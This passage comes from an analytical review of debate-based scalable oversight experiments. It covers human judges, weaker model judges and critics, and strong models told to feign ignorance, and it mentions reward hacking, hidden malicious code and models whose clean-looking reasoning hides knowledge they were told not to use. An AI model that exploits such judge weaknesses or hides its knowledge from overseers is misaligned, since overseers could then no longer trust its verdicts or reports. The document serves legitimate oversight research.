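How the researchers chose their debates also limits the conclusion. Before recruiting anyone, they showed every manipulated debate to six language models. They kept only the debates where at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it, and they regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already swayed at least one model. Padding or jargon not selected for its effect would probably sway people less.

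The result suggests that text selected for swaying models can also sway people. But every manipulated debate in the study had passed the screen, so without a rejected group for comparison, we can't tell whether passing it predicted anything about human judges. The selection would also bias a comparison between people and those six models, because it kept only debates on which the models moved the expected way. The researchers had planned to compare human and model judges but left the comparison out.

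The experiment also differs from debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, in which each debater is supposed to expose the other's tricks. When the researchers manipulated one side, they kept the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent objected to a fallacy or asked what a piece of jargon meant. The shift measures how susceptible the judges were, and a debater who could respond might have reduced it.

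### Speaking first, or having the easier story?

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. The paper treats the gap as an effect of speaking order, which would be a serious problem for debate because one side has to go first.

However, the speaking order never changed within a story. The true accuser spoke first in two stories, where accuracy was 72% and 66%, and second in the other two, where it was 51% and 29%. People may favour whoever speaks first, or the second pair of stories may have been harder. Four stories are too few to tell which, but running each story in both orders would help separate the two explanations.

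Overall, people did no better than chance. The reported percentages imply that about 51% of verdicts were correct on both the ordinary and the manipulated debates. This does not mean the debates were useless, because the experiment had no group that judged without a debate. The innocent suspect in each story was the one whom readers of the full mystery had most often thought guilty, so people might have done worse than chance without a debate.

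Participants were poor at noticing manipulation. Afterwards, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. That did not make them more accurate, because half of the manipulations supported the truth and distrusting those led to the wrong suspect. Even people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

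The evidence people relied on mattered more, at least in the necklace story. Of the 34 participants who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence, 29 were right. Only four of the 16 who gave other reasons were right, and many of the 16 had reasoned that the colonel's pockets gave him the opportunity. An experimenter could check whether a model judge makes the same mistake for the same reason, which would be better evidence that it judges like people than matching their accuracy.

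### Judges who already trust the model

An overseer who has used an AI system every day for a year and found it mostly reliable has reason to favour its answers, unlike a debate judge comparing two invented-looking accounts of a story. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people in a similar position to the overseer in *Confirmation Bias*.

In one study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants gave a probability, saw GPT-4's answer and updated their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4's answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide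 their research.

Research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. The guidance didn't improve accuracy. After about 16 hours of research per person, participants who received it were right on 73% of questions and the others on 74%, which is about as well as they would have done by accepting every answer. The guidance itself was part of the problem, since experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong.

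Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. Some of the rise in confidence may have been reasonable, since failing to find an objection to a usually reliable source is weak evidence that the source is right. Both groups saw GPT-4's answer, so the experiment could not measure how much the answer distorted the search. That would have required a group that did the same research without seeing it.

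The team had first tried a simple form of debate in a pilot with 192 people. Participants chatted freely with GPT-3.5 about similar questions, and half of them also read a model-written argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it scored significantly lower, at 69%, while those who also read the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model.

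Trust in the model may also partly explain Bowman and colleagues' result, in which people with an assistant outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts, they found that participants wrote fewer messages on the exam questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). They suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy would beat both baselines without anyone checking the model's reasoning, but it would stop working as oversight once the model knew more than the person about everything. The message counts are only suggestive, because people probably also write more messages about harder questions. The pattern did not appear for the QuALITY questions, where participants had no prior knowledge.

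A substitute judge that starts at 50% represents only overseers with no initial leaning. Michael and colleagues note that their experiment did not test the effect of strong prior views.

### What varies between people, and what screening removes

Researchers can measure prior belief by asking for a probability before the debate begins. Effort is harder to observe, so they check it indirectly. About a tenth of the tasks in Parrish and colleagues' one-turn study were traps. In the conditions with quotations or arguments, the wrong answer in a trap came with material from another question, which an attentive worker should have noticed. The 6.2% of workers who got fewer than 60% of the traps right lost access to the task.

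The detective experiment also controlled reading time. Each speech stayed on screen for a minimum time, based on a pace of 600 words per minute, and the researchers later excluded 29 of the 400 people who finished because they had read faster than 400 words per minute. Another two failed a question about what had happened in the story. In the necklace case, answering it correctly required only knowing that a necklace had gone missing.

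Time limits seem to matter little. In pilots for the one-turn study, giving judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference, and most submitted an answer before the time ran out. Stable differences between people were larger. Workers who did well with the story alone also tended to do well with the arguments (r = 0.43). Self-reported experience is a poor way to find good judges. In the detective experiment, those who claimed high familiarity with mysteries were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who claimed little.

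Judges' pay differs enough between studies that it could explain some of the differences in their results. The one-turn judges earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right, so most of their income depended on accuracy. In the detective experiment, a correct verdict added only 50 cents to the base pay of $4.50. Michael and colleagues paid by the hour and ranked judges on a leaderboard, which presumably motivates competitive debaters.

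Every filter also changes who the judges are. In the two-turn study, the researchers chose a group from 144 applicants, with a preference for teachers, writers and lawyers, and then kept the better half, which was 16 people. A model that agreed with these judges would resemble careful readers with professional experience of texts, but it could still predict the public's judgments poorly.

### Is the judge still a person?

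All of these checks were designed to catch carelessness, and they are much less useful against a participant who pastes the debate into a chatbot and submits its verdict. Parrish and colleagues published their studies before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they had little reason to consider this. Recchia and colleagues told their participants not to use generative AI, but the participants spent 20 minutes per question searching the web unsupervised and could have ignored the instruction.

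The detective experiment shows that ordinary screening would do little to catch participants who use chatbots. A chatbot can easily report that a necklace went missing. The minimum reading time leaves participants free to consult one, and the speed limit excludes people who finish too quickly but misses those who leave the page open while they work in another window. The bonus for a correct verdict gives participants a reason to use a chatbot. A program that completed the whole task by itself could also pass these checks if it waited long enough. Trap questions may make matters worse, since a current model would detect a mismatched argument at once and make its user look especially attentive.

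Participants who pass on a chatbot's answers would add noise to most surveys, but here they would undermine the purpose of the human sample by making human and model judges appear to agree more than they do. On QuALITY questions, a chatbot that has memorized the story would also give its user expert knowledge of it. Researchers can reduce the risk by using judges they know, working at set times, as Michael and colleagues partly did, but that brings back the small groups of unusual people that online recruitment was supposed to replace.

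## What can a weaker model stand in for?

The simplest replacement for a human non-expert is a language model that is weaker than the debaters. It may be smaller, come from an older generation, or score lower on the task. These properties often go together, but a model can have one without the others.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used general leaderboards, which it acknowledges are a limited measure, to choose judges weaker than its debaters. A smaller or older model is not necessarily a worse judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested judges from the Qwen3 family with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. On 419 deliberately tricky comparisons of two responses, accuracy rose from 46.3% for the smallest model, which is no better than guessing, to 67.8% for the largest. Most of the gain came between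 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. But on a broader set of 894 comparisons, the smallest model got 77.9% right and the largest 76.9%. In another family, MiniMax-M2, no release differed significantly from the one before it.

Measuring the judge on the task itself is safer, but a judge that scores below the debaters may still be much more capable than a non-expert. For example, the judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* solves about two-thirds of the competition-style maths problems without help.

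### How a weaker model differs from a layperson

Elasky and colleagues used five weaker models as judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. Qwen3-4B, the weakest of the programming judges, could solve 52% of the problems by itself, whereas someone who has never programmed would solve none. On the puzzles, a non-expert human may well do better than the models. The puzzles come from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. They need no specialist knowledge, but Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of them.

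Extra knowledge can also lead a judge to make mistakes that a layperson would not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a debate in which both debaters correctly agreed that a Python program worked, but the judge overruled them. In Python, the index −1 refers to the last item in a list, and the judge claimed that the program would accidentally overwrite this item. The line just above the supposed bug prevents this. A judge who knew no Python could not have invented this bug and would probably have accepted what both debaters said.

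A model can read a thousand transcripts without tiring, but it tends to repeat its errors. When Yang and colleagues combined several verdicts from the same Qwen3 model by voting, the errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. By contrast, pooling four people's answers raised accuracy by about nine points in Bowman and colleagues' QuALITY task.

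Mixing model families did not make the errors independent either, possibly because developers train their models on much of the same text. In a debate, if the judge and the debaters learned the same misconception, the honest debater may not notice it and the judge may not question it.

### Order and length

Model judges are also sensitive to features unrelated to a response's correctness. Their verdicts can depend on which response comes first (position bias) or favour the longer one (verbosity bias). When Yang and colleagues swapped the two responses in the tricky comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax releases changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. They measured verbosity bias by adding harmless padding, and the same Qwen3 model scored 0.547, while the MiniMax releases scored about 0.13.

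Across the eight judges in the study, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts (r = −0.957). But the latest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts, so even a more accurate judge needs to be checked for bias. These figures come from ordinary comparisons of responses, and the biases may be larger or smaller in a debate, where each side can point out the other's padding.

The detective experiment gave weak signs that padding and speaking order sway people, so they may have the same biases as models. But nobody has shown that the effects are equally large, so we can't conclude that models are good substitutes in this respect.

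The usual remedy for position bias, which is to have the judge read the debate in both orders and average the verdicts, also works differently for people and models. A model can judge the debate a second time with no memory of the first, but a person can't. If the eventual overseer is a person who will read each debate once, this correction makes the model more accurate but less like that person.

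### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a weaker judge can use a stronger model's criticism. Their tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A program can check the answers to both.

The stronger model, as proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of it, the critic, can agree or disagree with the solution because the experimenters do not assign sides. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and the weaker model decides whether the solution is correct.

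In every format, the judge sees the problem and the proposed solution. In answer-only judging, it sees nothing else. In open consultancy, it also reads the proposer's defence of the solution, and in a debate it reads both the proposer and the critic. A shorter form of debate stops after the critic's opening. Each model also tried to solve the problems alone, as a separate measure of difficulty.

Plain accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything. If 70% of the solutions are correct, such a judge is right 70% of the time without catching a single error. The study therefore scores judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions:

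$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{correct}} + F_1^{\text{incorrect}}}{2}$$

For incorrect solutions, *P* is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and *R* is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejected. The calculation for correct solutions works the same way. The judge that approves everything now scores only 0.41.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (%), debater / judge | Debate minus consultancy (points) | Critic's opening minus answer only (points) |
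|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The gains in the top three rows are significant and the differences in the bottom two are not. The debater's lead over its judge in solving problems does not explain the split. On the same programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B outscored its judge by 8.5 points and gpt-oss-120B outscored its judge by 8.7, but only the Qwen pair benefited from debate.

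The judges that benefited from debate were paired with critics that were better than they were at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The researchers compared how often the critic was right to agree or disagree with an answer with how often the judge was right when it saw only the answer. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points better in the Qwen3-4B pair, so neither judge had much to gain from the critic's opinion. Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the two whose judges did not benefit, so this more familiar explanation for why debate should work does not account for the difference between pairs.

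When Opus 4.5 judged puzzle solutions by seeing only the answer, it wrongly approved a solution in 16.0% of cases and wrongly rejected one in 21.0%. Adding the proposer's defence cut wrongful rejections to 2.5% but raised wrongful approvals to 27.7%, because a fluent explanation makes both good and bad solutions look better. Adding a critic to the exchange reduced wrongful approvals to 18.5% and wrongful rejections to 0.8%.

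Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening. For the three pairs that gained from debate, verdicts after the opening matched those after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. With the Opus models, stopping after the opening cost an estimated $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for the full debate.

The size of the benefit is less certain than it appears in the table. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and do its own check. When the researchers removed these instructions, debate's advantage for Qwen3.5-35B fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The advantage fell to 3.3 points when they kept the instructions but replaced the judge with the debaters' own model. In both cases the score after a debate hardly changed, while the score after a consultancy rose. So about half of the advantage came from instructions that made the judge worse at assessing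 a solution without a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, removing the instructions lowered the scores instead, so the best prompt differs between substitutes.

Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. Both puzzle pairs benefited and two of the three programming pairs did not, so the kind of task may partly explain the difference.

Faulty answer keys can distort such results too. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of the failing solutions after a debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced the difference largely to ambiguous tasks and broken tests, which caused defensible programs to be marked wrong. They later reviewed the 1,140 tasks, mostly using models, and flagged 646.

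### Checking a critique or taking it as testimony

A good critic helps little if the judge does not check the critic's claims. One of the programming problems gives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and asks for a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* nodes. A node's size counts the node itself and every node below it, and the sizes must add up to *s*. The proposer's program treated any *s* of at least *n* as large enough.

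The critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when all the other nodes hang directly from the top one, so that the top node has size *n* and the others have size 1 each. The judge had approved the program when given only the solution. Given the objection, it worked out the minimum itself and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. Three nodes give a total of at least 5, so no such tree exists. The judge rejected the solution because the program would have tried to build one.

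In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the critic pointed out that a program of a few lines printed 4 instead of 1 when the input was 0. The judge wrote a table of test cases in which it wrongly stated that the code handled 0 separately, and it approved the program with 99% confidence. A judge that behaves like this weighs the critic's statement against the proposer's, even though the program that could settle the matter is available to it.

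To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the verdicts. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 88% of cases in both formats. No person verified these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the fall from 82% to 31% is too large to attribute to Opus's labeling errors.

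Whether a layperson checks a claim herself or trusts someone else's judgment may depend on the claim. She could confirm with pencil and paper that three nodes give a total of at least 5, but would have to rely on someone else to tell her what the code does. A model that traces every line is a poor substitute for her, as is one that stops checking as soon as it sees a second opinion. Comparing how often people and models check each kind of claim would reveal these differences, even when their overall accuracy is the same.

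### What a single strength score hides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict the outcome of oversight from the general strength of both sides. Their measure of strength was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They then estimated separate ratings for how well each model did as a judge and as a debater. In this system, borrowed from chess, a judge rated $E_J$ picks the correct side against debaters rated $E_D$ with probability

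$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_D - E_J)/400}}$$

Each debate had three rounds, and the experiment used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three of the datasets, including QuALITY, models with a higher general rating were better judges, while the debaters' general strength made almost no difference, probably because a stronger dishonest debater also faces a stronger honest opponent. On the fourth dataset, which consists of yes/no questions, neither the judge's strength nor the debaters' made much difference.

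From these trends, the researchers estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the overseen model were 400 points stronger than the first overseer. For three other games, including one in which the overseer looks for hidden malicious behaviour in code, their estimates were between 9.4% and 13.5%. Debate looks much better only because a judge who flips a coin is right half of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimate also goes beyond the data, since the models in the study, all from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points.

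Engels and colleagues warn that Arena ratings may partly reflect how well a model's answers please people. A rating also doesn't measure whether a judge already knows the answers or whether it checks a critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge shows how much checking can matter, since it was only six points behind Qwen3.5-35B at solving the programming problems. Laypeople can't be placed on the Arena scale because they are among the voters whose choices determine the ratings.

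### Is the model itself the overseer?

These differences from a layperson are a problem only if the weaker model is supposed to imitate a layperson. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that it doesn't have to, because developers could naturally use a previous generation of models to judge the next one during training.

There are good practical reasons to expect this. Training requires judging far more outputs than people can read. Human judgments collected in advance go out of date because the model changes as it trains and starts to produce outputs that nobody has rated. Many important tasks, such as open-ended research, have no answer key that could replace the judge. A company about to train a new model also already has an older one, and months of experience with how it behaves.

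On this view, an experiment in which Opus 4.5 judges Opus 4.6 is a small version of the real arrangement, and the judge is not a substitute for a human. The experiment should therefore capture the judge's unusual profile of strengths and weaknesses. If the judge favours long answers or shares the debaters' misconceptions, the experimenter has found a defect in the future overseer. An experiment with a human judge would not reveal that defect, so a human would be a poor substitute for the model for this purpose.

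Engels and colleagues extend the idea to a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. People would need to vouch only for the first model. But the chain works only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time.

However, many proposals keep human approval as the final standard. Someone has to decide that the first model in the chain deserves trust. At the other end, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept an answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out. Some tasks in between also depend on people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks that need this kind of oversight. It is hard to say what would make a model's verdict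 on these questions correct, other than agreement with what people would conclude after careful thought. A model that judges them is therefore standing in for people again, even if no person reads the debate.

The gap between a person and a superhuman system may also differ in kind from the gap between two generations of models. Opus 4.5 solves fewer puzzles than Opus 4.6, but it can probably follow most of what its successor writes about them. A person may not be able to follow a superhuman system that well. In their theory, Engels and colleagues assume that skill at an oversight task stays flat until the overseer reaches a minimum level of general ability, and then rises. They give the example of a toddler, who never wins at chess.

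If the weaker model in a pair benefits from a critic, it is above that minimum. A person may be below it on some future subject. A better critic would not help her then, because she could not understand the objections well enough to check any of them. A person may also be above the minimum on tasks where a model is not, as the grid puzzles suggest.

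## Can a strong model judge as if it did not know?

A weaker model knows less, but it also reads and reasons less well, and it may still know the answer. An experimenter could instead instruct the most capable model available to judge as a layperson would, using only what the debaters tell it. If the model complied fully, it would follow a long argument as well as an attentive adult and lack only the facts. The experimenter could also change which facts it lacks by rewriting a paragraph of the instructions, so that the same model judges one debate as if it had no medical knowledge and the next as if it had no legal knowledge.

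This is feigned ignorance. The knowledge is still in the model, so the method depends on how well the model can act without it.

### What the instruction asks for

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a patient on the blood thinner warfarin can safely start eating a large portion of spinach every day. A strong model knows that this is risky because the vitamin K in spinach works against the drug. To stand in for a layperson, it must not mention vitamin K in its verdict unless a debater has. It also must not use what it knows, for example by crediting the honest debater for a vague argument because it recognizes what he means. And it has to make a layperson's mistakes. Someone who knows only that spinach is healthy may side with the debater who says so, especially if he sounds confident.

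An experimenter can read a judge's verdicts to check whether it states the fact it is supposed not to know. To detect whether the judge uses that fact, she needs to compare its verdicts with those of a judge that cannot know it. To find out whether the judge's mistakes are realistic, she needs data from people.

### Forecasts of events that have already happened

The closest thing to a full test comes from forecasting. Researchers want to test models on past events because waiting for new ones takes months or years, but a model's training data may include the outcomes. Some researchers have therefore told models to use only what was known before a certain date.

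Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured how well this works with nine models. They used yes/no questions from tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. The paper gives the number of questions as both 470 and 477, and its counts for individual models support 477. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest training cutoff, so every model had probably seen the answers. The other 276 were meant to have resolved after the latest cutoff, so that no model could have seen the answers.

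The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when none of the questions had resolved. On the older questions, following it meant feigning ignorance. On the newer ones, the models were truly ignorant of the outcome. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01. If the instruction worked, a model would score about the same on both sets of questions.

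The models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models were trained on so much text about elections and wars that they can't easily ignore it.

Even the 48% may overstate how well the instruction works. If a model has information that an event happened but gives it a probability of only 70%, it scores 0.09 instead of 0. That is closer to the score of a forecaster without the information, but the model still has the information, and it will never be confidently wrong in the way a person can be.

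Having the models reason in writing before they answered made little difference once the instruction was in place. GPT-4o checked this reasoning and found no references to anything after the date limit in 98.8% of the answers from the three models trained specifically for reasoning, and in 98.2% of those from the other six. But the reasoning models had a larger gap between old and new questions. Their gap was 0.086, against 0.064 for the other six, when they answered directly, and 0.097 against 0.067 when they reasoned in writing first.

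Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training which rewards both tidy reasoning and correct answers teaches a model to justify an outcome it already knows. The reasoning models may also have remembered more outcomes to begin with, and the comparison doesn't adjust for what each model knew. With three models in one group and six in the other, the ranking is less certain than the finding that clean reasoning doesn't show that a model is ignorant of the outcome. On the Russia–Ukraine question, for instance, a Gemini model wrote that lasting ceasefires are rare, suggested a starting point of 10% to 20%, and ended at 4%. That reasoning follows the instruction, but a reader can't tell whether the model lowered its estimate because of the historical record or because it remembered the outcome.

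### Were the later questions harder?

The gap could also arise if events after the cutoff were harder to predict. To test this, the researchers compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, so it could not know the answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2's ended later. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose answers neither model could know, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so it was not the better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff rather than at a shared date.

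This is good evidence against the objection, although the paper contains careless errors about dates. It gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. Its own rule excludes questions from late 2024 from both the old set and the new one, yet those two sets account for all 477 questions. One question used as an example of true ignorance asks whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025, but the model's reasoning cites a report from November 2024. The model clearly was not ignorant, and it also broke the instruction. But such errors would make the measured gap too small, because they put known answers among the supposedly unknown ones.

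Metaculus forecasters, who made their predictions before the events, provide another check. They scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. The paper contrasts this with a gap of 0.13 for the models. Both groups of models averaged a gap of less than 0.1 under the instruction, so 0.13 is too large to be that gap. It is close to the gap without the instruction that the 48% reduction implies. The fair comparison is with about 0.07, the average gap over the nine models when they answered directly. This is still more than six times the human difference, so harder questions can explain only a small part of the gap.

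### Rating things a persona has never heard of

In forecasting, leaked knowledge makes a model's answers more accurate. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaked knowledge in opinions, where no answer is correct. Some companies and social scientists have language models play survey respondents, who may never have heard of the product. The study gave models short descriptions of such people and had the models rate obscure but real supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations from 1 to 7.

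A rating of 4 for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, doesn't show whether the model used its knowledge of it, because someone who doesn't know it might also choose 4. The researchers therefore invented a twin for each item, with a similar-looking name that suggests the same kind of thing, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. A persona who knows neither should rate them about the same, so the difference between the ratings indicates how much the model's knowledge of the real item affected its answer. The researchers discarded 697 of 1,158 candidate names because at least one model in the study claimed to recognize them. They used 178 pairs, 88 with favourable documented facts about the real item and 90 with unfavourable ones.

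In the main condition, the prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item. In a separate test with 24 real items, two models each answered 96 direct questions about whether the persona knew the item, and neither ever claimed to know it.

In the ratings, by contrast, personas across five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families rated favourable items 0.324 points above their twins (95% interval 0.243 to 0.407). The effect ranged from 0.188 to 0.407 across models, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins.

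For unfavourable items, the average difference was close to zero, but this average combined opposite effects.

| Real item's rating minus its twin's, from Lee and colleagues | Favourable facts | Unfavourable facts |
|---|---|---|
| All items | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Household chemicals (how safe is it?) | +0.29 | −0.57 |
| Brands (how likely are you to buy?) | +0.51 | +0.63 |

Where the question asked directly about a documented hazard, as it did for chemicals and food additives, personas rated the harmful items 0.359 points below their twins. For brands and civic organisations, they rated the real items 0.438 points higher despite the unfavourable facts. A name may seem more trustworthy simply because the model has met it before. If familiarity raises every rating by *f*, and the facts raise or lower it by *s*, then

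$$d_{\text{fav}} = f + s \qquad d_{\text{unfav}} = f - s$$

where each *d* is the difference between the real item and its twin. Half the sum of the two differences gives *f*, and half their difference gives *s*. For household chemicals *f* is −0.14 and *s* is 0.43, so the facts dominate. For brands *f* is 0.57 and *s* is −0.06, so familiarity accounts for nearly all of the effect. This calculation assumes that good and bad facts have equally strong effects. The researchers also grouped the questions only after seeing the average near zero, so the pattern needs confirmation on new items.

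The most serious objection is that an ignorant person might prefer the real names too. "Psyllium husk" sounds more like something a shop would sell than "Psyllyer humb". The form of a name clearly matters, because models without a persona rated twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than twins of unfavourable ones, even though none of the twins exist. Lee and colleagues had no human participants, so their results can't show how much of the 0.324 is normal for an ignorant person. The effect is also modest compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between good and bad items when a model played an expert.

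Familiarity alone could matter a great deal in a debate. A dishonest debater may need to invent a drug trial or a theorem. A model judge could then lean towards the honest side just because it does not recognize the name, whereas a layperson would find a real trial and an invented one equally unfamiliar.

### Simulated students and their mistakes

A convincing stand-in for a non-expert must also make the mistakes a non-expert would make. Education researchers have tested whether models can do this because they want simulated students for training teachers and trying out exam questions. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models answer questions from medical licensing exams, English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. In one condition, the prompt told the model to be a student with a limited grasp of the subject.

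Playing a weak student usually changed a model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. GPT-5 got 94.6% of the medical questions right as itself and 93.9% as a weak student. GPT-4.1 improved on SAT reading, from 88.8% to 91.5%. The prompts said little about what a weak student is like and gave no examples of real mistakes, so a more detailed description might have worked better. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier programming study in which GPT-4 produced implausible patterns of bugs without guidance, but realistic ones when the prompt listed common errors and how often students make them.

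That remedy requires data on human errors, which exist for beginners' programming because thousands of students take the same course. Nobody has a comparable list of the errors that laypeople make when they judge debates about contract law. Collecting one would require running much of the human study that the model was supposed to replace.

Lower accuracy alone would not make a strong model judge like a non-expert. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) requires that a simulated student's mistakes follow from the stated limits of its knowledge. A model that knows the answer and picks a wrong one at random on 30% of questions has a believable score, but its errors are unrelated to what a student finds difficult. A judge model that erred this way would give noisier verdicts but would be no easier to mislead with a bad argument.

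Simulating a student's response to correction is even closer to judging. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played a student who had given a wrong answer because of a particular misconception. They then received feedback that addressed that misconception, feedback that addressed a different one, or a bare statement that the answer was wrong. A real student should change her mind mainly when the feedback addresses her mistake, but the models changed their answers at nearly the same rate in all three cases. Some of this failure may be because the prompt did not state the misconception, so the models had to infer it from the wrong answer. Still, a judge that gives up a false belief whenever someone objects would make almost any debate look helpful, even if the objections were poor.

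Teachers also find simulated students too attentive and too sophisticated in their language, according to research summarised in *StudentSim* (2026). Human debate judges sometimes miss a clear argument or stop reading after one round, and telling a model to forget some medical knowledge does not reproduce these lapses. Some researchers now use training instead of prompts. *PS²* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a model on deliberately flawed solutions to get a consistently weak student.

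### Where prompting partly works

Instructions to forget can work some of the time. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested three models with prompts that set an earlier knowledge cutoff. When a question asked directly for a fact that had changed, such as who the US president was in a given year, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. For words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok", they switched to the older meaning about 70.0% of the time.

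It fell to 19.2% when the forbidden knowledge affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after the cutoff. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that the pandemic affects its answer. A debate judge would face this harder version, since no prompt can list every fact that might affect a verdict.

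Models trained for reasoning did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 72.3% of cases, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training, succeeded in 15.2% with the same prompt. This seems to conflict with the forecasting study, in which reasoning models leaked more. A possible explanation is that the Olympics question has a definite answer that someone without the knowledge would give, and a capable model can work it out because it knows what to leave out. But nobody can calculate what probability a model would have given if it had never read about an election, or what verdict it would have reached in a debate without knowing the answer.

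The wording of the prompt matters too. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate their cutoff in a short sentence and then recall dated facts relevant to the question. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, while telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%. The researchers suspect that free reasoning brings up the events the model should ignore. They excluded questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, so their success rates are not directly comparable with the 19.2%.

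They also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, while telling it to pretend that its knowledge ended up to nine years before each event. The correct answer was always "no". The model answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with both additional steps. This is an easy case because the question names the event that the model must pretend not to know, yet about a tenth of the answers were wrong even with both steps.

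These gains make prompting worth refining, but they only show that the model gives different answers, which it can do by predicting what an ignorant person would say. That skill could still be useful in a judge if the model knows how laypeople respond to arguments, though the student experiments give little reason to assume it does.

### Filtering what the model may use

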